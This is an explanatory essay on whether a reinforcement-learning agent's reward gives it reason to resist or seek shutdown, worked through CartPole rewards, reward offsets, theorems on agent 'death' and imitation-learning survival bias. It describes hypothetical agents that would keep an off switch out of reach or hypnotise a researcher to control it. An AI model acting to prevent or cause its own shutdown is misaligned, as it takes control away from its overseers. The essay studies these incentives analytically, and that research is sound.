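# Whether a reinforcement-learning agent's reward gives it reason to resist shutdown

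## What is the puzzle about a game-playing agent and its off switch?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, usually a simulated one. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it comes to choose the actions that bring in more reward. Researchers have used this method to build agents that match or beat human players at Go and StarCraft II, and they test new algorithms on much smaller tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Every one of these agents runs on a computer that somebody can switch off. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have mostly asked whether powerful future systems would have reason to resist being switched off, since such systems might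 be able to prevent it, but the question is hard to answer even for an agent that balances a pole.

Suppose that a superhuman AI is playing Pac-Man or CartPole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. It knows enough about the world to work out that it is in a simulation on a researcher's computer. It also discovers that by moving the character or cart in a peculiar pattern, it can hypnotise the researcher into doing things, including turning the computer off. The hypnosis is fanciful, but its only purpose is to give the agent an action with effects outside the game. An agent that wants reward would presumably have her rewrite the program to give impossibly large rewards. It is harder to say whether the agent should want her to turn the computer off, want her not to, or be indifferent.

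The difficulty seems to disappear if we replace the superhuman player with a pole-balancing agent that a student writes while following a beginner's tutorial. This program does not represent the possibility that the power fails while the pole is still up, so it has no estimate of how good or bad that would be. Someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee has considered both and ranks them equally, but the tutorial agent does not rank shutdown at all, so it is not strictly indifferent. The superhuman agent can foresee the shutdown and cause or prevent it, so its behaviour will amount to some ranking. Yet it plays the same game for the same reward, and that reward did not give the tutorial agent any ranking of shutdown.

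The superhuman agent has no obvious value to assign to shutdown. Assigning zero treats shutdown as if the agent stayed somewhere without reward for the rest of the game, but the rules of CartPole and Pac-Man include no such place. They also don't include a maze with endless pellets and no ghosts, or one with endless ghosts, and it isn't obvious why the place without reward is a better guess than these. Nor does a value of zero make the agent indifferent to shutdown. If it expects a total reward of 100 from playing on, it has good reason to stop the researcher from using the off switch, and if it expects −100, it has good reason to get her to use it.

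### CartPole and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The usual version of CartPole comes with Gymnasium, a free software library of practice environments. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes its rules. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole standing on it. The joint between them has no motor, so the agent can keep the pole up only by moving the cart. At each step the agent must push the cart left or right, always with the same force. Before choosing, it receives the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. All four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, so the cart begins near the middle of the track with the pole nearly upright. Each step earns a reward of +1, including the step on which the pole falls. The library also offers a version that gives 0 for each step before failure and −1 for the step on which the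 agent fails. The game ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from the vertical, if the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps.

The four numbers make up the state of the game: together with the next push, they are all one needs to compute what happens next. A task with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper that presents the library, list the parts of such a process. There is a set of states S and a set of actions A. A transition function T gives, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward function R assigns a number to every combination of a state, an action and the state that follows; in symbols,

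R : S × A × S → ℝ.

Another part gives the probability of starting in each state. The full list also covers games where the agent sees only some of the state, such as a card game with hidden hands, but in CartPole the agent sees all of it.

One run of the game, from the starting position to the end, is an episode. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, and in CartPole a policy can be as plain as "push towards the side on which the pole leans", though that one does not balance the pole for long. What a good policy should maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. In the textbook treatment by Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, later rewards usually count for less:

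Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at that step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the pole falls on the third step, the return from the start is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or 2.9701. A reward that comes a hundred steps after the next one counts for about 37 per cent as much. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. If the pole never fell, the plain total of the rewards would grow without limit, but the discounted return would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Sutton and Barto treat pole-balancing both as a task whose episodes end when the pole falls and as a continuing task with a discounted return. Whoever trains the agent chooses the discount factor, which is not among the parts that Towers and colleagues list and is not set by CartPole's rules.

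The same return can be written one step at a time, as it appears in notes on *Reinforcement Learning*:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, with G_T = 0,

where T, in this formula, is the final step of the episode. The return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state, and at the end there is nothing left to add. That small condition, G_T = 0, is where the mathematics puts a number on an ending, and the argument about shutdown is largely an argument about which endings it covers.

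The remaining term is the value of a state under a given policy, which is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. With γ = 0.99, a state in which the pole is nearly upright has a value close to 100 under an excellent policy. If the pole is at 11 degrees and falling too fast for any push to save it, the state has a value of 1, because the next step earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

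### Termination, truncation and shutdown

An episode of CartPole can stop because the pole falls, because it reaches the 500-step limit, or because the power goes off. These are quite different events mathematically, though they may look similar on the screen.

A fall is a termination, which means the task has reached a state that its own rules mark as final. Success can also terminate an episode, since termination depends only on the state reached. Theorists like to write an MDP as if it ran forever, so, as Towers and colleagues explain, they usually represent termination as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. The designer has therefore set the value of everything after the fall to exactly zero, and no one has to guess it.

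The ending at step 500 is a truncation, which the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* defines as an ending caused by a condition outside the MDP. A separate piece of code, wrapped around the game, counts the steps and stops the episode. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* notes that the resulting signal differs from the termination signal, which the game itself sends as part of the MDP. The four numbers the agent receives don't include the step count, so a pole in a given position looks the same on step 499 as on step 20, and under the rules of the game both would continue to a next state. A correctly written learning algorithm therefore enters an estimate of what the agent would have gone on to collect after a truncation, rather than a zero.

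The choice between the two signals changes what an agent learns to do. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing game that stops after a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car on the next bend, because the episode ends before the car gets there. The agent has reason to drive as though the race went on if the finish is a truncation, which is slower but keeps the car on the road. Until version 0.26, the older library from which Gymnasium descends reported both with a single "done" signal, and much code treated every "done" as a termination, even when it was a truncation.

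The designer partly decides whether the end of an episode counts as termination or truncation. A time limit that belongs to the task, like the final whistle in football, counts as termination, and the agent's observations must then include the time remaining for the process to stay Markov. Physics doesn't determine how to classify going out of bounds, which is truncation for a robot in the Farama Foundation's guide but termination for the cart in CartPole.

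In CartPole, shutdown (switching off the agent itself) is neither of these. The game advances only when the surrounding program calls a function named "step", which takes an action and returns the next observation and reward. When the power goes off, nothing calls the function, so there is no next state or reward, and no signal tells the learning algorithm which rule to apply. The reward for shutdown is undefined rather than zero, because the reward function R takes a state of the game as its third argument, and "computer off" isn't one. The transition function leaves no room for shutdown either, since the probabilities of the possible next states already add up to 1. An agent that took the MDP for a complete account of its future would be certain that there would always be a next state. The superhuman player knows that it can be switched off, but its reward function wasn't built to handle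 that possibility.

Shutdown also differs from the other endings in what may happen next. After a fall or a time-out, the program normally sets the cart back near the middle and starts a new episode. After a power cut, the machine may never run again. Or, if the researcher saved the contents of its memory, she can resume the episode a week later at the step where it stopped, and the record of states and rewards will show no gap. A designer can give shutdown a value by adding an "off" state to the task and attaching a reward to it, but this changes the MDP, and the original game still assigns shutdown no value.

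### What an agent should do and what it will do

"Should the agent mind?" can be a question about an ideal maximiser, a hypothetical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected return. In CartPole, we can calculate whether such an agent should push left or right, because the MDP determines each push's expected return. For the hypnotic pattern that ends with a dark screen, the calculation needs a number that the MDP does not supply. People may disagree about whether one number is the natural extension of the game's reward or no number is more correct than another, but watching an actual agent would not resolve this dispute, because it is about what follows from a definition.

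An ideal maximiser is an agent by definition, but whether a given trained network resembles one, especially in situations that never came up in training, is an empirical question. Training changes the numerical settings inside a program until it scores well, and many different programs score well at CartPole, including very simple formulas that turn the four numbers into "left" or "right" and represent nothing else. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that this need not produce a system that seeks reward. Another essay, *think carefully before calling rl policies agents*, recommends calling the product of training a "policy", because "agent" assumes that it has aims before anyone has checked.

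An agent might also have goals about the world, such as keeping a real pole upright in a real laboratory or keeping a factory producing. Such goals can extend to a future without the agent, just as a parent who buys life insurance has coherent preferences about a future without the parent. They rank the outcomes in which the agent is off along with all the others, and so supply the missing term. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, addresses the difficulty that remains, which is how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, that try neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and that otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents satisfying some harmless-looking conditions will often act to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so requires them to give something up.

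People who disagree about whether the pole-balancer would resist shutdown are often answering different questions. Some say it can't care, because the game has no state in which it is switched off. This is a claim about the reward function. Others say it will resist, because it can't balance the pole once it is off. This assumes the agent has a goal that extends beyond the game, to a pole that is still there after the agent has stopped. Both arguments could be sound on their own terms, but a network trained on a thousand episodes of CartPole might still do something neither side predicted, because its behaviour depends on what it learned in training.

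## What does CartPole's reward say about the end of an episode?

A designer who only wants the pole balanced can use either of CartPole's two rewards. The default gives +1 for every step, and the alternative gives 0 until the pole falls and −1 when it does. As long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones, an ideal maximiser should push the cart the same way under both. But if we add an off switch and count being off as zero, the default reward gives the agent reason to prevent the switch from being pressed, while the alternative usually gives the agent reason to press it.

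### The failure signal

The −1 is older. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) trained a system of two neuron-like units to balance a pole on a cart. One unit chose the pushes, and the other, the critic, learned to estimate how well the attempt was going. The system's only training information was a "failure signal", according to Barto, Sutton and Watkins in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. The signal arrived when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit an end of the track.

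A signal that comes only at the end of an episode can still teach the system what to do much earlier, because the critic learns from its own estimates. After each step, the critic adds the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the new state, and moves its estimate for the old state towards that sum. Suppose the signal is −1 and the critic's estimates all start at 0. The first fall lowers only the estimate for the last state before the fall. On a later attempt, the state before that one leads to a state with a lower estimate, so its own estimate drops too, and with further attempts the change spreads to earlier states. A perfect critic would give −1 to a state from which the pole falls on the next step, −0.99 to a state one step earlier (if γ is 0.99), and −γⁿ⁻¹ to a state from which the pole falls on the n-th step.

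This scheme gives no reward for keeping the pole upright. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (Jervis and Fallside, 1992) describes the balancing as a by-product of avoiding a penalty. Jervis and Fallside connected the 1983 controller to a real pendulum and found that it improved as it learned.

Sutton and Barto's textbook gives both kinds of reward in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. With separate episodes, the reward can be +1 for every step without a failure. In the endless case, where the pole returns to vertical after each failure, it can be −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with discounting. The chapter notes that in either case the agent gets the highest return by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. It relates the return in the endless case to −γᴷ⁻¹, but the version of the passage in an AI Stack Exchange answer has −γᴷ. The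 exponents differ only in whether K includes the step on which the pole falls, as it does in −γᴷ⁻¹.

Gymnasium's default reward differs slightly from the textbook's +1 because it also gives +1 on the failing step. In May 2024 the library's developers added an option called sutton_barto_reward, which the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* describe as stopping CartPole from returning 1 on terminating states. The option also changes the reward on every other step. The episode still ends at the fall, so the option matches an exercise in the textbook chapter on what happens to the return if pole-balancing has separate episodes, discounting and a reward of −1 for failure. George Washington University's course page *Addressing Sparse Rewards* presents the option as the sparse-reward version of the game, in which the agent has the same task but gets no useful feedback until it fails.

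### Why both rewards rank policies alike

Suppose the pole falls on step K, and ignore the 500-step limit. Under the default reward, the return from the start is

D = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹ = (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

To get the short form, multiply the sum by γ and subtract the result from the original. Everything cancels except the 1 at the front and the γᴷ at the back, which leaves (1 − γ)D = 1 − γᴷ. Under the alternative, only step K brings a reward other than zero, and that reward comes K − 1 steps after the first one, so the return is

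P = −γᴷ⁻¹.

To see how the two are related, rewrite the formula for D as γᴷ = 1 − (1 − γ)D and divide both sides by −γ:

P = −1/γ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × D.

With γ = 0.99, this becomes P = −1.0101 + D/99. If the pole falls on step 200, D is 86.60, so P is −0.135. The multiplier on D is positive whenever γ is between 0 and 1, so an episode with a higher return under the default reward also has a higher return under the alternative.

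That would settle the matter if each policy always dropped the pole on the same step. But the cart starts in a random position, and a policy may choose its pushes partly at random, so a policy determines only the probabilities of the different values of K. If the relation between D and P were a curve, two maximisers could both rank longer episodes higher but differ on whether a steady policy ranks above a risky one with the same average. The relation is a straight line, so the average of P over many episodes is −1/γ plus the same positive multiple of the average of D, and both maximisers rank the policies the same way.

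If a policy gives the pole a one in a thousand chance of falling on every step, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91.0, under the default reward. Under the alternative, it is −0.001 divided by the same denominator, or about −0.091, which matches the formula. A policy that never drops the pole gets 100 and 0, the highest possible return under each reward. The same reasoning applies from any point in an episode if we count K from there, so the two rewards give the same ranking of individual pushes as well as of whole policies.

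### What an off switch does to the agreement

Suppose the agent can press a switch that ends the episode, as well as push left or right. The press earns 0 and no reward follows it, which makes it a termination, like the fall. Any difference between the two endings must therefore come from the reward for the step that ends the episode.

The default agent maximises the default reward, and the penalty agent maximises the alternative. Both are ideal maximisers, and we assume for now that each can balance the pole only until step 200. Playing on gives the default agent an expected return of about 86.6 and the penalty agent about −0.135. Pressing gives either agent 0, so the default agent does better by playing on and the penalty agent does better by pressing. The table gives the same comparison for other numbers of steps before the fall, with γ still at 0.99.

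| Step on which the pole will fall, counting from now | What the default agent gives up by pressing | What the penalty agent gains by pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 63.40 | 0.370 |
| 200 | 86.60 | 0.135 |
| 500 | 99.34 | 0.007 |
| never | 100.00 | 0 |

The size of each gain in the 200-step row depends on the scale of the rewards, so it doesn't show that the default agent has a strong reason and the penalty agent a weak one. Multiplying all the penalty agent's rewards by 99 would raise its gain to 13.4 without changing any of its choices. Only the direction of each agent's preference stays the same at every scale. The default agent has reason to keep the switch out of reach however soon the pole will fall. The penalty agent has reason to press it unless it is certain never to drop the pole, in which case it is indifferent. Even if it plays very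 well, with a one in a thousand chance of dropping the pole at each step, pressing the switch still gains the agent 0.091.

The penalty agent's return from the start is 0 whether it presses the switch on step 1 or step 199, because either way it avoids the only negative reward in the game. If it can predict a fall, it can balance the pole until no push will prevent the fall, and press then. The switch also makes the game a poor test of balancing, because a clumsy player that always presses in time gets the same return as one that balances the pole forever. The penalty agent therefore no longer has any reason to balance well, whereas without the switch it had reason to delay the fall for as long as it could. The default agent never has reason to press, and it still has reason to balance.

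### Where zero falls on each scale

The formula that links the two returns also shows why they part ways over the switch. It turns every default return into the matching return under the alternative, and two maximisers will agree about any set of outcomes if the formula links their scores for all of them. It links their scores for every possible fall, and for a pole that never falls, but the switch scores 0 for both agents. When D = 0, the formula gives

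P = −1/γ,

which is about −1.0101 when γ is 0.99. To share the default agent's view of the switch, the penalty agent would have to lose 1.0101 by pressing it. This is slightly worse than the worst thing that can happen in the game, a fall on the very next step, which costs it 1. There is a simple reason for that. The default agent earns 1 even if the pole falls on the next step, but nothing if it presses the switch, so on its scale pressing is like a fall that happens one step too early to earn anything.

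By the same formula, a P of 0 corresponds to a D of 1/(1 − γ), or 100, which is the return for never letting the pole fall. So the penalty agent ranks the switch equal to perfect balancing, while the default agent ranks it below the quickest possible failure. We can't tell which of them is right from how policies rank in the original game, because both agents rank all those policies identically.

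The zeros after the end of an episode also affect the agent differently under the two rewards. Under the alternative reward, the agent is penalized when the pole falls. Under Gymnasium's default reward, it earns the same +1 on the failing step as on any other, so a fall is bad for it only because the rewards then stop. We can check this by continuing to count rewards after the cart returns to the middle, as in the textbook's endless version of the task. Under the default reward, every step then earns +1 whether the pole falls or not, so every policy has a return of 100 and the agent has no reason to balance the pole. It would still lose 100 by pressing the switch. Under the alternative reward, an agent that drops the pole on every 200th step has a return of about −0.156, slightly worse than before because later falls now count too, and it still gains by pressing.

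The textbook's +1, which the agent does not earn on a failing step, still gives it a reason to balance after this change, because in the endless task it equals the alternative reward plus 1 on every step. In the version with separate episodes, pressing the switch and falling on the next step both score 0, so the default agent does not care which it does. If it also earned +1 on the failing step, it would rather drop the pole at once than press the switch.

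If we take the reward literally, an agent's aim is to maximise the total reward it receives. It receives none while it is off, so its total from then on is 0, and two agents with different rewards can consistently want different things. This correctly describes the two maximisers once the switch is part of the game, but it is less convincing as an account of what the original game implies about shutdown. A designer can swap the default reward for the alternative without changing which policy is best, perhaps to see whether an algorithm can learn from a sparser signal. It would be odd if that choice also settled whether the agent should want the computer turned off. If the rewards only record which policies are better at balancing, the agents' opposite attitudes to the switch come from the extra assumption that being off counts as zero.

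### Counting shutdown as a failure

We can bring the two agents closer by giving the penalty agent the same −1 for pressing the switch as for letting the pole fall. Playing on until a fall on step 200 still earns −0.135, so pressing lowers its return by about 0.865. It has reason to avoid the switch unless the pole is going to fall on the next step, when it is indifferent because both choices earn −1. Matching the default agent exactly would take a penalty of 1.0101, but a penalty of 1 is enough to remove any reason to press. Treating shutdown as a failure makes hardly any difference to the default agent. It earns +1 on the failing step, so it would give up 85.6 by pressing instead of 86.6.

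The textbook chapter describes a task that includes shutdown from the beginning. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office and earns a reward for each one. If its battery runs flat, it must shut down and wait for someone to rescue it, for which it receives a reward of −3. It then carries on with a full battery. The value of that shutdown is −3 plus the discounted value of the rewards the robot can expect afterwards, so it may well be positive. The task's designer specified the reward for a shutdown and what happens next, but CartPole's designers specified neither.

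### Leaving out the discount

The argument that both rewards rank policies alike requires γ to be below 1. If γ is 1, so that a reward counts the same however late it comes, the default return is K and the alternative return is −1 for any episode in which the pole falls. The multiplier (1 − γ)/γ is then zero, so the penalty agent has no preference between dropping the pole after ten steps and after ten million, and can only try to make it less likely that the pole ever falls. The switch still has opposite effects on the two agents. If the pole would otherwise fall on step 200, the switch lowers the default agent's return by 200 and raises the penalty agent's by 1.

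With no discount, the two rewards can also rank policies differently in ordinary play, even if the 500-step limit is restored and only rewards within it count. For example, one policy might always drop the pole on step 480, while another drops it on step 10 half the time and otherwise reaches the limit. Under the default reward, the first scores 480 and the second averages 255. Under the alternative, the first scores −1 and the second averages −0.5, so the order is reversed. The Farama Foundation lists Gymnasium's target score as 475 for the default reward and 0 for the alternative, so the first policy meets the default target but gets the worst possible score under the alternative.

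An exercise in the textbook chapter shows the same flaw. A robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. After a while, its designer finds that it isn't getting any faster. If the robot always finds the exit eventually, its return is 1 however long it takes.

### Losing a point on every step

For a maze, the chapter mentions a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which gives the robot a reason to hurry. In CartPole, the same reward would discourage balancing the pole. If the agent receives −1 on every step, including the last, its return over K steps is −(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ), the negative of the default return. This reverses the ranking of policies, so the best policy drops the pole as soon as the physics of the cart allows. With γ at 0.99, the return is −9.56 if the pole falls on step 10 and −86.6 if the agent balances it until step 200.

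This agent also has reason to press a switch that scores zero, since even the quickest fall scores −1. The penalty agent has reason to press it too, although without the switch it would balance the pole as well as it could, while this agent would knock the pole over. The maze robot has the same incentive. Its reward gives it good reason to find the shortest way out, but pressing a switch that scores zero beats even the shortest route. A robot 200 steps from the exit would score 86.6 more by switching itself off immediately than by walking to the exit.

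## Can adding a constant to the reward make an agent seek its own end?

CartPole's default reward is +1 per step. Subtracting 2 makes it −1 per step, which gives an ideal maximiser reason to drop the pole. The subtraction keeps the difference between any two rewards the same, and it doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends. But if the task can end, the subtraction can make an agent seek the end instead of avoiding it.

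### What the constant adds up to

Call the constant c. This is the reward offset, which the agent receives on every step while it runs, on top of the ordinary reward. If the task never ends, the agent receives c on every step whatever it does, so its return changes by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, adding c = −2 to the reward at every step lowers every policy's discounted return by 200, so the best policy is still the best and the agent has no reason to act differently.

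If the episode ends after K steps, the agent receives c only K times, which adds c(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ) to the return. We can split this into two parts:

c/(1 − γ) − γᴷ × c/(1 − γ).

The first part is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The second part is the value, discounted to the start, of receiving −c on every step after the end, for ever. Adding c to the rewards before the end therefore has the same effect on behaviour as leaving them unchanged and giving the agent −c on every step afterwards. For example, subtracting 2 from each of CartPole's rewards has the same effect as giving the agent 2 points per step for ever once the pole has fallen.

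### When it pays to stop

Suppose the agent can stop now, and that it would then collect a reward of z on every step for ever. Usually z is 0. Stopping is worth z/(1 − γ). Let V be the best return the agent can expect if it does not stop now, including any payments of z that it would collect after a later end. Continuing is better only if V is greater than z/(1 − γ), or

(1 − γ)V > z.

The left-hand side is the steady reward per step that would be worth V if the agent received it forever. When z is 0, the condition depends only on the sign of V.

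For example, a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 on each of the 20 steps before delivery and 50 on the step when it hands over the parcel, which ends the task. It can also press a switch that ends the task immediately with a reward of 0. With γ at 0.99, the 20 steps contribute −18.2 to the return and the delivery contributes 40.9. The trip therefore returns 22.7, so the robot has reason to make it. The table shows the return from delivering the parcel and from pressing the switch when the designer adds a constant to all the robot's rewards.

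| Constant added | Press the switch now | Deliver the parcel | Wander about for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −15.4 | −300 |
| 0 | 0 | 22.7 | −100 |
| +2 | 0 | 60.7 | 100 |

If −2 is added to the reward, the robot's best option is to switch itself off. Adding +2 makes it best never to deliver the parcel, because every step then earns 1 and a delivery would end those earnings. The robot still has reason to deliver if the constant is between about −1.19 and 1.52.

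The break-even condition gives the same answer. Adding −2 is equivalent to setting z to 2, so the trip is worth the original 22.7 plus 161.9 for the steps after the delivery, or 184.6. One per cent of that is 1.85, which is less than 2, so the robot should stop. If the designer also added the constant to the steps after the end, the values of all three options would change by the same 200 and the robot would deliver the parcel in every case.

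### Two theorems about death

The cases are clearest when all the rewards have the same sign. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a theorem for each sign. Their agent, AIμ, is an ideal maximiser that knows the probability of everything its environment might do. It dies when it receives no more observations or rewards and so takes no more actions. They show that, for a maximiser, dying is equivalent to entering an absorbing state where every reward is 0.

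Both theorems assume that the rewards are bounded and that the agent always has at least one action whose value is not 0. Martin and colleagues leave out situations where every action has a value of 0 because the agent has no interesting decision to make in them. Both theorems also concern actions that lead to certain and immediate death.

By Theorem 7, if no reward is negative, AIμ will not take an action that leads to certain death. No reward follows such an action, so its value is 0. By assumption, some other action has a nonzero value, which must be positive because no reward is negative. The deadly action is therefore not the best one available.

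If every reward is negative, AIμ will take a deadly action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). A deadly action again has value 0. Any action that leaves some chance of survival may bring another negative reward, so its value is below 0, and the deadly actions are the best ones available.

Theorem 8 requires the rewards to be strictly negative. If some of them can be 0, the agent may be able to do as well by living as by dying, like the CartPole agent that loses a point only for dropping the pole and is certain never to drop it.

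Theorem 7 rules out only certain death, so the agent may still risk dying. Suppose it can either earn 0.5 per step for ever or take a gamble that has a 40 per cent chance of killing it and otherwise earns it 1 per step for ever. With γ at 0.99, the safe option is worth 50 and the gamble is worth 60, so the agent has reason to gamble even though all the rewards are positive.

Together, the two theorems show that whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on the range of its rewards. When rewards run from 0 to 1, which Martin and colleagues call the standard choice, death is the worst outcome for the agent. If the designer subtracts 1 from all of them, death becomes the best outcome. They find this surprising because adding a constant to the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, normally doesn't change which policy is best. Adding a constant can change it here because the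 reward for death stays at 0 while the other rewards shift. Martin and colleagues suggest that a designer might shift the rewards on purpose, as a safety measure.

An agent that has to learn about its environment may be wrong about which actions are deadly. Martin and colleagues also study AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts by giving every computable environment some probability, then updates those probabilities from experience. AIXI can never observe its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, even if the true chance does not. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. If its rewards were all negative, that belief would give it a reason to jump.

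### Rewards of both signs

Neither theorem covers the delivery robot, which has both negative and positive rewards, so the break-even condition has to be checked in each state. The same agent can have reason to avoid the switch in one state and to press it in another. With no constant added, the robot expects a return of 0.3 if it has 40 losing steps ahead, so it should carry on, but with 41 ahead it expects −0.7 and should switch itself off.

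A large enough constant removes this dependence on the state. If the designer adds more than 1, all the robot's rewards are positive and Theorem 7 applies in every state. If the designer subtracts more than 50, all the rewards are negative and Theorem 8 applies. Between these extremes, the sign of the next reward isn't enough to tell whether the robot would seek its own end, because that reward is −1 whether the robot has 40 losing steps ahead or 41.

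### Imitation learners that loop or quit

Researchers have seen both kinds of behaviour in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert doing the task instead of from a reward written by a designer. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that the expert, not the agent, took a given action in a given state. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent earns more by acting like the expert.

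Two formulas for this reward are common: −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both rise with D, but the choice between them matters because, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, these systems implicitly assign a reward of 0 to every step after an episode ends. The positive formula therefore gives the agent an incentive to keep the episode going, while the negative formula gives it an incentive to finish.

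They illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from the second state to the first before following the expert's route. The expert never goes back, so once the discriminator is trained, that move earns 0. The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the steps on both routes, so D is 0.5 and the positive formula gives a reward of 0.301 (with logarithms to base 10). The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 0.477. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.77 and the route with one loop has a return of 1.06. If these rewards stayed fixed, looping between the two states for ever would have a return of about 15. Copying the expert would have a higher return than looping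 only if the first move earned less than about 2 per cent of what the move to the goal earns.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) generalise the example in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for every action the expert would take and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect R once, or it can step away and back for ever, collecting 0, R, 0, R, .... The loop has a discounted value of γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R if γ is 0.618 or more, and almost 50 times R if γ is 0.99.

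Jena and colleagues then trained agents on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three tasks, it can also end early in failure. Opening any of four doors ends GoToDoor, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or the lava ends the episode. Besides the two usual formulas, they tried fixing D at one half, so that every step earned the same reward, either positive or negative. These two constant rewards contain no information about the expert and differ only by an offset. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, from three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

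| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, from the discriminator | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive, constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, from the discriminator | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Negative, constant | 100 | 25 | 38 | 0 | 65 |

With positive rewards, the agents hardly ever completed a task, and their episodes ran until the time limit. Jena and colleagues call this "survival bias". With a constant negative reward, the agent solved Empty every time, although it had learned nothing from the expert. Reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. They use "termination bias" for the tendency to end an episode by any available route. This bias accounts for the results in GoToDoor, where the agent went to the nearest door, which was sometimes the red one. It would also explain the zero in RedBlueDoors, since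 opening the blue door first ends the episode sooner.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an absorbing state to the task and having the discriminator learn a reward for it, as it does for every other state, instead of assigning 0 reward to the steps after the end. If the expert's episodes typically end, the absorbing state resembles expert behavior and gets a higher reward. The return on the final step is then the reward for that step plus γz/(1 − γ), where z is the learned reward for the absorbing state. They tried using this formula directly, but training was much more stable when the algorithm worked out the value step by step.

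A single value of z applies to every ending, whether the agent has reached the goal or stepped in the lava. Jena and colleagues argue that the method can therefore fail when a task has a wrong way to end. In their tests it succeeded in only 26 per cent of GoToDoor episodes and 76 per cent of DistShift episodes. They tested their own version of the method, which learns only from the agent's latest attempts. The original also reuses old attempts, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

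Their own proposal is the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below. Agents trained with it succeeded in at least 91 per cent of episodes in each of the five tasks. They call it neutral, but a reward can take either sign and still have its zero in the wrong place. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that early in training the discriminator easily tells the clumsy agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end its episodes early. That does little harm in Empty, where the task is to end the episode, but a lot of harm to a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls.

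Results from simulated robots fit this explanation. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks. The positive formula, −log(1 − D), had normalised scores between 0.91 and 1.10 on all of them. The negative and neutral formulas did well in HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, and in Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target, but they scored close to 0 in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant.

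Wang and Li's results also show that a positive reward is not always enough. Using D itself as the reward, which runs from 0 to 1, worked in every task. Using eᴰ, which runs from 1 to about 2.72, did equally well in HalfCheetah but scored 0.56 in Hopper, 0.24 in Walker2d and −0.01 in Ant. The reward eᴰ is roughly D stretched, with 1 added, so the two do not differ only by a constant. An agent trained on eᴰ earns at least 1 per step however little it resembles the expert, and Wang and Li suspect that this harms early training.

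### The same algorithm with opposite biases

A user may not know which bias a program has. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tests to find out. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or end the episode by going to a third state. Every step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep going in the first and stop in the second. An imitation learner is given only the expert's behaviour and must infer from it whether to stop.

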